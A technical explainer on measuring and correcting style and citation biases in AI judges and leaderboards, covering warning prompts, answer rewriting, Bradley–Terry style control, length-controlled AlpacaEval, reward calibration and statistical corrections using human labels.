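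The trained notes improved resolution much more than they reduced bias, lowering the style index by only 11%. A note can also indicate whether a change is stylistic or substantive. Deciding that is part of the judge's task, so some of the gain may come from the helper's assessment.

OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of only 0.078 when it also received papers from the idea's field. But it gave nearly the same score to everything and never scored the stronger idea above the weaker one.

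### Stricter warnings and lost distinctions

Warnings can cause a similar loss in judges that otherwise work well. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied this with TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark in which one of two answers has surface signs of research, such as source titles, citation markers and blocks of quoted evidence. The main judges are GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and all may call a tie.

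When the citations added nothing to the content, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons on general-knowledge questions, Claude in 50.9% and DeepSeek in 47.2%. With source titles alone, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited version 58.8% of the time. Extra length does not explain its preference, because it nearly always rejected an answer that Zhao and colleagues had merely padded. With a strict warning, all three judges called a tie every time, so the warning removed all of the bias if bias is measured as departure from indifference.

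Zhao and colleagues then tested five prompts of increasing strictness.

- **L0** asks for the better answer and allows a tie.
- **L1** adds that the judge should not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited or sourced.
- **L2** tells the judge to ignore citation formatting, source labels, length and polish unless they add necessary information.
- **L3** puts correctness first. If both answers are correct, the judge may use complete support or specific reasoning as a tiebreaker.
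- **L4** orders a tie whenever both final answers are correct, even if one gives better support.

Zhao and colleagues ran the prompts on two sets of 100 pairs in which both answers reach the same correct conclusion. In the "soft" set, the plain answer is slightly more specific and the cited one more generic. GPT-5.5 picked the cited answer 50.5% of the time at L0, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10.0%. At L1, the mildest warning, all three figures were zero. The researchers call these choices wins for the worse answer because of how they built the pairs, but both human annotators preferred the plain answer in only one pair out of 100.

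In the "moderate" set, the cited answer leaves out a step of the evidence. For example, both answers say where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, but only the plain one explains how the community named in the evidence is connected to the Black Seminoles. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. The table shows how often each judge, including two smaller open models, chose the plain answer.

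| Judge | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. In this set, a real difference in quality outweighed the citations. Even at L0, the judges chose the cited answer in at most 0.5% of comparisons, so the stricter prompts had almost no bias to remove.

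The collapse at L4 is mostly due to the judges following the prompt, which tells them to call a tie when answers differ only in supporting detail. L3 is more informative because it explicitly allows the judge to use that detail, yet Claude called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma in 57%. The loss also depends on the material. On 50 pairs of financial questions, Claude still chose the better answer 94% of the time at L3, but DeepSeek did so only 46% of the time.

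This loss would not have shown up in a test with obviously wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues report that the three commercial judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was wrong.

### Correct ties and harmful ties

A tie can therefore be right or wrong, depending on the pair. It is the right verdict when two answers differ only in their citations. It is also reasonable when people can't tell which answer is better, and in the soft set at least one annotator called a tie on 96% of the pairs. But in the moderate set people called a tie on only 9% of the pairs, while at L3 Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42% of them and DeepSeek on 33%.

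These extra ties did not fall on the difficult pairs. A person had also called a tie on only 12% of the pairs that Claude tied, barely more than the 9% expected if Claude's ties had fallen at random. The figure for DeepSeek was 15%. An operator therefore can't interpret a rise in ties after a warning by itself, without testing the judge on pairs with a known quality difference.

Harmful ties make a better system look equal to a worse one on a leaderboard, and in training data they hide a difference the model could have learned from.

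Yin and colleagues' prompts forbid ties, which makes sense when one answer is wrong. But when the answers are equivalent, forcing a choice doesn't solve the problem, because the judge has to choose on some irrelevant ground. It may pick the answer in the first position instead of the one with citations.

### Rewriting both answers first

The alternative is to remove the cue before the comparison. A simple program can strip bold type and headers, but deleting citations may also delete the evidence they contain. Zhao and colleagues' method, TRACE, therefore uses the judge to separate the cue from the evidence.

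In the first call, the judge reads both answers and fills in a fixed record for each. The record covers the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. It omits source titles, citation markers and document labels. In the second call, the judge compares the two records without seeing the original answers. An earlier version focused on correctness and could lose differences in support, the same fault the strict warnings had.

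After this rewriting, the judges, including those that had called many ties at L3, chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate pairs. The three commercial judges called every equivalent pair a tie. In a small ranking of systems, GPT-5.5 had given a system with citations 98.2% of the possible points and the same system without them 66.6%. After rewriting, the scores were 83.2% and 83.0%.

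The high recovery rate does not prove that the comparison itself became fairer. Zhao and colleagues point out that the first call may do part of the judging, because the record has a field for missing support. Once that field lists a missing step for one answer, the second call has little left to decide. The judge also still sees the citations in the first call, so they could influence what it records. Separating the two effects would require further tests, for example with records that people have filled in.

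Rewriting can leave small differences in place or even introduce them. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek directly compared the systems with and without citations 400 times, choosing the one with citations 4 times and the one without once. After rewriting, it chose the one with citations 23 times and the one without 5 times.

Rewriting uses about four times as many tokens as a single verdict and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or roughly 20 dollars per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. Whether rewriting is worthwhile depends on the judge. For Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma, it recovered many distinctions that L3 had lost. For GPT-5.5, L3 kept 99% of the distinctions in a single call, the same as rewriting. A correctness-first prompt also reduced how often GPT-5.5 chose the cited system in the direct comparison, from 371 to 2 times out of 400.

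## Controlling for style in leaderboard scores

Style control corrects the scores that an analyst calculates from the verdicts, and leaves the answers, the prompt and the verdicts unchanged. The analyst uses the verdicts to estimate how much length and formatting helped answers win, then works out what the models' scores would be if their answers were alike in style. This needs no extra calls, whereas rewriting the answers before judging needs them for every comparison.

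The method needs only verdicts and texts, so it works on human votes as well as AI feedback. Much of the evidence about it comes from human votes.

| Leaderboard | Who gives the verdicts | Style features in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | A judge (GPT-4 Turbo) | Length |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | A judge (GPT-4 Turbo in the tests below) | Length, headers, bold text, lists |
| Chatbot Arena (now Arena) | The public | The same four, plus tone and emoji in a 2025 analysis |
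| Compar:IA, run by the French government | The public | Length and formatting |
| RSI Arena, a 2026 experiment on models that AI agents had trained | Conference visitors and people online | Length, headers, bold text, lists |

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry regression

To write the Bradley–Terry model for a whole leaderboard, let $X_i$ be a list for comparison $i$ with one entry per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others. If $\beta$ is the list of the models' strengths, the left-hand model wins with probability $\sigma(X_i^\top\beta)$. Style control adds a second list, $Z_i$, which holds the differences in style between the two answers, and a coefficient for each of them in $\gamma$:

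$$P(\text{left wins})=\sigma\big(X_i^\top\beta+Z_i^\top\gamma\big)$$

The analyst fits $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. Setting $Z_i$ to zero then gives the probability of a win when the two answers have equal style. This probability depends only on the strengths in $\beta$, which a leaderboard with style control uses to rank the models.

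LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced this version with four features: the number of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. Each enters as a relative difference,

$$z=\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the values for the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens thus counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens ($z=0.02$) and for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 ($z=0.33$). LMSYS then normalised the differences. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, use the same features and describe this step as standardising, so one unit is one standard deviation of the relative difference.

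The coefficient for length was 0.249, so between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer wins $\sigma(0.249)$, or about 56%, of the votes. This equals a 43-point advantage on the Elo scale. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, an answer one unit longer would be nearly twice as long as the other answer.

The regression can separate length from strength only because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose that models A and B write equally long answers to half the prompts and each wins half of those votes. On the other half, A's answers are two units longer and A wins 62% of the votes. A wins 56% overall, so the ordinary regression puts it 43 points ahead. With style control, the regression attributes A's higher win rate on the second half to length and rates the models equal. But if A's answers were always one unit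 longer than B's, the votes would fit equally well with A being stronger or with voters favoring longer answers.

When style features are correlated, each one's coefficient also depends on which others are in the regression. In LMSYS's regression, the coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, they rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056, presumably because longer answers tend to have more formatting. The coefficient for lists therefore does not predict what would happen if someone added a list to an answer.

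### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Leaderboards scored by AI judges used this kind of correction before those based on human votes did. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and reports the model's average probability of winning. Its developers originally randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, a model could raise its win rate by giving longer answers.

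Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They modelled the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$P(m\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,g_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the strengths of the two models. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_m$ is the effect of length for this model. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so that making a very long answer even longer adds little. The last term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others, with $g_x$ as the difficulty of the instruction and the $\psi$ terms as the models' sensitivity to it. To get the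 controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average over the instructions:

$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}}=100\cdot\mathbb E_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,g_x\big)\Big]$$

The baseline still scores 50% against itself. Adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores, because each model has its own regression and only $g_x$ is shared.

To test the correction, the team prompted six models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's win rates ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it, a range about three quarters narrower. The range narrowed less for all but one of the other models. Since the correction also raised their win rates, the last column compares the ranges in log-odds.

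| Model | Concise and detailed, before | Concise and detailed, after | Reduction in the gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 51.6% | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.2% | 98% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 23.2% | 21.6%, 33.8% | 42% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 30.3% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 22.0% | 33% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0%, 2.9% | 4.5%, 6.8% | −15% |

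Not all of the remaining gap is bias. A model's shorter answers may leave out something useful, and a judge should score them lower for that. The test changes content along with length, so it can't show how much of the gap an ideal correction would remove.

The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though with a p-value of 0.07 the gain could be chance. Chatbot Arena's ranking had no style control at the time, and its voters liked long answers too. If the gain is real, GPT-4 Turbo probably preferred length more strongly than the voters did, so removing the whole effect still brought its ranking closer to theirs. An analyst who wants the judge to match people, rather than be indifferent to length, could subtract only the amount by which the judge's length coefficient exceeds the human one, provided that both come from the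 same pairs of answers.

A length correction can itself be gamed. Someone could cut all of a model's answers to a few characters, except the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before length, and the manipulated length-controlled rate fell to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages the win rate on prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline with the win rate on prompts where it wrote less, was far more vulnerable. The same manipulation raised that score by 40.8 points.

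AlpacaEval is now mainly of historical interest, since its judge and baseline both date from 2023, but the regression approach has spread to other leaderboards. According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Compar:IA also switches it on by default. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another human-preference leaderboard, Scale AI's, which controls for loading time as well as length and markdown.

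### A judge's preference for detail and markdown

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* used LMSYS's four features to control for style in a judge's scores, with formatting measured relative to length. The researchers told three models to write in different styles and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with the Arena-Hard-Auto baseline. The table gives the scores without and with style control.

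| Instruction to the model | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 → 41.7 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| Give as much detail as possible | 53.5 → 39.8 | 80.0 → 71.2 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 44.9 → 34.9 | 74.5 → 69.3 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 → 39.9 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 → 39.5 | 68.2 → 61.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |

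Before the correction for style, asking for detail raised every model's score, including Llama's by 9 points. After the correction, the same instruction lowered every score by 1.9 to 4.3 points. None of the instructions beat the default style any longer, which supports the paper's claim that developers can't raise a controlled score by adding length or markdown.

The Llama answers with extra markdown suggest that the correction sometimes goes too far. They were about as long as the default answers, with over twice the density of bold text and three times that of headers, yet the judge scored the two versions almost equally (44.9 and 44.5). Style control then took 10 points from the markdown version and 2.8 from the default one. If the two versions were equally good, the correction subtracted a bonus that the judge had never given. But concentrating on markdown may have made Llama's answers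 worse, and the judge may have favored the formatting enough to make up for it. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Style control also reduced the correlation between a model's score and its average answer length from 0.36 to 0.19. With style control on both the judge's verdicts and Chatbot Arena's votes on difficult English prompts, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards was 0.986, compared with 0.949 when only the Arena votes were controlled. The judge and the public therefore rank models similarly after the same adjustment, but that adjustment could have removed some differences in quality from both leaderboards.

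### What changed on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS recalculated Chatbot Arena's ranking with control for length, for formatting and for both. Several models share a rank.

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

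The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout, but on difficult prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to share first place, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Small models that had ranked alongside much larger ones lost the most. These changes fit what many users suspected. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini did so well and Claude so badly. But a ranking that matches users' expectations isn't necessarily more accurate, since those expectations may be wrong.

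By 2025 some models on the site were writing more emotional answers. In April of that year, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of each answer to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones, but these figures don't control for the model or the length of its answer. In the full regression, the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 (negative) to 0.029 (very positive), and the coefficient for emoji was close to zero (−0.004). Length still had a much larger coefficient, at 0.238.

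Even so, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that the experimental Maverick was customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

However, a harsh tone is sometimes part of a correct answer. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this reflects users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. A regression based only on tone can't distinguish this requested mockery from needless hostility.

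### Estimates from 2026

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models from Compar:IA. In a regression that included length, formatting and several measures of language, a one-standard-deviation difference in length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, and a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text raised them by 11.0%. With differences of that size between equal models, the longer response would win about 52% of votes and the one with more bold text about 53%. These figures are not comparable with LMSYS's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the raw differences rather than the relative ones.

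The largest estimate they consider reliable was 16.8%, for variety of vocabulary. They measured it as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, so it hardly depends on total length. Whether variety of vocabulary is a matter of style is debatable, since an answer that covers more material or uses precise technical terms will also have a more varied vocabulary.

A model's rank can depend heavily on which style features the regression controls for. gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places when the regression controlled only for formatting, and 48 when it also controlled for length and language. In the second regression, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's own leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder, a factor that distorts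 the comparison, is partly a matter of interpretation. Anyone who publishes a style-controlled ranking therefore has to say which features it controls for, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the uncontrolled ranking beside it.

RSI Arena is much smaller. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model to be an assistant, and people compared the resulting models with one another and with NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own trained version. In a second stage, the agents used the votes to improve their models, and people compared the new versions. Huang and colleagues estimated the style coefficients separately for each stage, using 795 votes from the first and 1,096 from the second.

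| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 (95% interval) | RSI Arena, stage 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

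With so few votes, the regression can't reliably estimate each feature's effect. Bold text appeared important in the first stage but irrelevant in the second. A small leaderboard can still correct for style as a whole, because the corrected scores depend on the features' combined effect, but its coefficients for individual features are weak evidence about what voters like.

At the top of the second-stage ranking, NVIDIA Instruct had 1,134 points and the model that GPT-6 Astra trained had 1,041. With style control they were level, at 1,054 and 1,061. Yet in 65 direct comparisons held after the main voting, people chose NVIDIA Instruct 39 times and the other model 18 times. Some of these comparisons used web search, and the ratings exclude those, but the preference is clear. According to the regression, the models would be level if their answers had the same style. But users get a model's answers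 as they are, so the uncontrolled result may be more relevant when choosing a model to use.

### When longer answers are also better

Answer lengths are not assigned at random, so if long answers are often more complete, the regression's coefficient for length includes the value of the additional content. Suppose that an extra unit of length adds 0.10 to the log-odds of winning through appearance alone, and that answers one unit longer also tend to contain useful material worth another 0.15. The regression cannot separate the two effects and estimates a coefficient of about 0.25. Controlling for length then takes 43 points from a model whose answers are typically one unit longer, although 26 of those points came from better content.

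LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced style control. It called the analysis observational and noted that, on a reasoning question, a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. Including a strength for each model in the regression accounts for a model whose answers are always better and always longer, but not for one that writes more on the prompts where it has more to contribute. Even so, including model strengths lowered the estimate for bold text on Compar:IA from 29.1% to 11.0%.

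If style control removed mostly bias, the corrected ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on anyone's taste. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven benchmarks of ability, including GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and FrontierMath. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven, and controlling for every feature lowered it with six. On the broadest measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703 with control for formatting and to 0.635 with control for every feature. Each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models, and none of the changes was statistically significant, so the results don't show that style control made the ranking worse. But they also don't support the idea that it made the ranking a better measure of ability. The benchmarks may also miss qualities that voters reasonably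 care about, such as clear explanation.

Results for one model in RSI Arena show why it is hard to separate style from substance. At first, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote answers with a median length of 61 tokens and came last even with style control. After the second stage, its median was 508 tokens, and its controlled score had risen from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 35 below. If the regression had fully removed the effect of length, writing more could not by itself have narrowed the gap. The longer answers may have been better, since a reply of a few words often leaves the question half answered, or a single coefficient may understate the penalty for very short answers.

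The effect of style also varies with the length of the answers and the conversation, which a single coefficient can't capture. On Compar:IA, being one standard deviation longer raised an answer's odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% in conversations with one question but by only 3.1% in longer conversations. An average coefficient deducts too much from a model's score when formatting hardly affected the votes and too little when it affected them strongly. It may have deducted too much for the heavily formatted Llama answers.

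### What a randomised test would add

LMSYS planned to run randomised trials of length and markdown, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues still described their analysis as observational, and in 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were recommending such an experiment. A site could randomly assign voters to see the same answer either with its formatting or as plain text. Because the content would be identical, any difference in win rates would come from the formatting. The analyst could then use this estimate in the regression instead of the observational coefficient. By repeating the test for different tasks, the site could also learn where formatting matters most.

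Length is harder to randomise, because a longer version of an answer nearly always contains something the shorter one lacks. A trial also can't show whether voters are right to prefer the formatted version, since formatting can help the reader.

A randomised test of style is much easier to run on an AI judge than on the public, since it requires only additional calls to the model. Cue-perturbed pairs are in effect such a test, if the rewriting leaves the substance intact. An analyst could estimate $\gamma$ on these pairs and keep it fixed while fitting the models' strengths to the leaderboard's verdicts. The correction for padding or markdown would then reflect the judge's measured bias, regardless of how often longer answers are better on that leaderboard.

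### Corrected scores, unchanged labels

Style control adjusts the leaderboard scores but not the verdicts behind them. If a judge chose a padded answer over a better short one, the padded answer is still the winner in the data. A developer who uses those verdicts as preference labels will pass on the judge's preference for length, however well the leaderboard corrects for it.

The fitted regression can't repair the labels either. With style held equal, it gives the same probability for every comparison between the same two models, whatever they wrote. AlpacaEval's version accounts for the difficulty of each instruction but not the substance of each answer. Even with all the style features, Zilinskas and colleagues' regression correctly predicted only 64.2% of the individual votes on Compar:IA. That can be enough to rank models over thousands of votes, but it is a poor basis for relabelling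 a single pair. To correct training data, developers need an adjustment for each answer, such as subtracting the length trend from its reward score.

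## Calibrating judge scores after the fact

Calibration adjusts a judge's output after the fact to fit a known standard. Unlike style control, it can correct training labels as well as totals. The term covers three operations: softening overconfident verdicts, subtracting a cue's average effect from each answer's score, and using a small sample of human labels to correct a total such as a win rate. Another method, from 2026, combines several judges and tries to filter out the biases they share.

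| Operation | What it changes | Human labels | Known cue | What has to stay stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softening verdicts | The label for each pair | None | No | Nothing |
| Subtracting a cue's trend | The score of each answer | None | Yes | The average score at each level of the cue |
| Correcting a total | A win rate or accuracy | Typically a few hundred | Only if the judge's errors depend on it | The judge's errors |
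| Combining judges | The combined score of each answer | None, or a few as a check | No | The way the judges' scores vary together |

### Softening overconfident verdicts

When the judge in *Constitutional AI* gave its verdict directly, its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, so answers that it gave an 80% chance of being better were better about 80% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning made the calibration worse, because the reasoning typically stated which answer was better and the judge then gave that answer a probability close to 1, even when the choice was close. Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, changing anything above 0.6 to 0.6 and anything below 0.4 to 0.4. They could also have obtained softer labels by sampling several lines of reasoning for each pair. Clamping to between 0.2 and 0.8 had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Without clamping,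 the trained models gave more extreme responses. The researchers report these comparisons as qualitative impressions, without measurements.

Clamping limits the damage from a biased label because it trains the reward model toward a smaller difference in scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or 4.6 points, and a label of 0.6 to a difference of only 0.4. If the judge chose an answer for its length, the reward model learns a much smaller error. But clamping never moves a probability across 0.5, so the judge still prefers the same answer and the bias score doesn't change.

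Clamping also weakens correct labels. The judge in the earlier example picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, so its labels give length a bonus of 0.41. If it also picks the better of two unequal answers 90% of the time, its labels give quality a lead of 2.20. If clamping turns every label into 0.4 or 0.6, the average labels are 0.52 and 0.58, which correspond to a bonus of 0.08 and a lead of 0.32. Both are much smaller, but the bonus has grown from less than a fifth of the lead to a quarter of it. Clamping therefore protects the trained model mainly by reducing the reward for every feature, good or bad. A developer who rescales the rewards to their old range loses that protection.

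### Subtracting the trend of a cue

Correcting a specific bias means treating answers differently according to the cue. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, do this for reward models without retraining them. They assume that the reward $r$ of an answer $x$ is the sum of a calibrated reward $r^*$ and a bonus $b$ that depends only on a measurable cue $c$, such as length in characters:

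$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b\big(c(x)\big)$$

The procedure has four steps.

1. Score a batch of answers and record the length of each.
2. Estimate the average reward at each length. The simple version averages the rewards of all answers of similar length. The more robust version, locally weighted regression, fits a straight line around each length and gives the nearest answers the most weight.
3. In the robust version, repeat the fit with less weight on answers far from the curve, so that outliers don't distort it.
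4. Subtract the value of the curve at each answer's length from that answer's reward.

Suppose a 1,500-character answer has a reward of 2.6 and a 500-character answer has a reward of 2.0. If the average reward is 2.1 at the longer length and 1.2 at the shorter, subtracting the averages gives corrected rewards of 0.5 and 0.8, so the short answer wins. The curve of average reward against length can be steep among short answers and flat among long ones, which a single regression coefficient cannot capture. Correcting 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

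The team tested the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The average strength of the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Subtracting a fixed penalty per character lowered it only to 0.209, partly because the same penalty is too large for some reward models and too small for others. The drop to 0.023 is close to automatic, because the team fitted the curve to the same answers on which they measured the correlation, so it is weak evidence that the method removes over 90% of the bias.

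The RewardBench score rose by 2.93 points on average, or by 3.11 when the team applied the fixed penalty first. The regression method lowered five models' scores, by about one point at most. However, RewardBench favours short answers, and always choosing the shorter one gives 60% accuracy overall and 90% on the hard chat questions. When Huang, Qiu and colleagues multiplied the curve by a constant before subtracting it, the average gain was largest at 1.4, a setting that penalises length. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from favouring short answers, as the benchmark does.

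Training results are better evidence that the corrected rewards are useful. Across four combinations of language model and reward model, training on the corrected rewards led to answers 15% to 24% shorter than training on the original rewards did. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose by about 7 to 10 points.

The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, the subtraction also removes credit for their better content, as style control does. The assumption can also fail for a particular set of prompts, for instance if users ask for very brief replies. A developer who wants to match people's preference for length, rather than remove it, can partly correct for these problems by setting the constant below 1, but needs human judgments to choose the value.

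Huang, Qiu and colleagues extended the method to other cues and other kinds of judge. Correcting for the number of markdown lists raised the RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Correcting for length and markdown together raised it by 2.58, less than correcting for length alone. The researchers suspect this is because the two cues are correlated and the combined method weights them equally. For a judge that compares two answers, they converted its probability of preferring one answer into log-odds and subtracted the trend against the difference in length. Rankings from GPT-4's corrected verdicts then agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as those from length-controlled AlpacaEval.

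The simple version improved most models trained by DPO, whose probabilities can also serve as rewards, but it cut the score of Qwen1.5 72B Chat from 71.5 to 49.9.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

If only the total matters, an analyst can leave the individual scores alone and work out how the judge's errors distort the total. Let $\theta$ be the share of comparisons that a model wins according to people, and $p$ the share that it wins according to the judge. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of true wins that it reports as wins, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of true losses that it reports as losses. Reported wins consist of true wins that the judge recognises and true losses that it gets wrong:

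$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the misclassification correction:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If the judge reports 60% wins, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.6+0.7-1}{0.9+0.7-1}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=50\%$$

Of 100 comparisons, the model wins 50. The judge correctly labels 45 of those as wins but also labels 15 of the 50 losses as wins, so it counts 60 wins in total.

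The same judge would underrate a very strong model, giving it a win rate of 84% when the true rate is 90%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true win rate of 75%, so subtracting the same 10 points from every model's score would be wrong.

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and add a confidence interval. An analyst estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The interval has to cover the uncertainty in these two rates as well as in $p$. With $n$ comparisons by the judge alone, and $m_1$ true wins and $m_0$ true losses in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

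$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The quantity $q_0+q_1-1$, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the example it is 0.6. The smaller it is, the more the division magnifies errors in the estimated rates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction on six older models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average error for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they spanned 18 to 27 percentage points, too wide to separate closely matched models.

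### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels in a simpler way. The analyst measures how far the judge's average exceeds the human average on the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the full set. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it,

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j-Y_j\big)$$

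where $\hat p$ is the judge's reported rate, $m$ the number of labelled comparisons, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ the judge's and the human label for comparison $j$. If the judge reports 60% wins on the labelled sample where people report 50%, the analyst subtracts 10 points. The method doesn't require error rates, and it also works for graded scores.

A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's contribution to minimise the estimate's variance. If the judge is poor, the weight approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The table applies these methods to the example above, assuming 200 human labels, half of them wins, and an unlimited number of AI verdicts.

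| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Misclassification correction | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |
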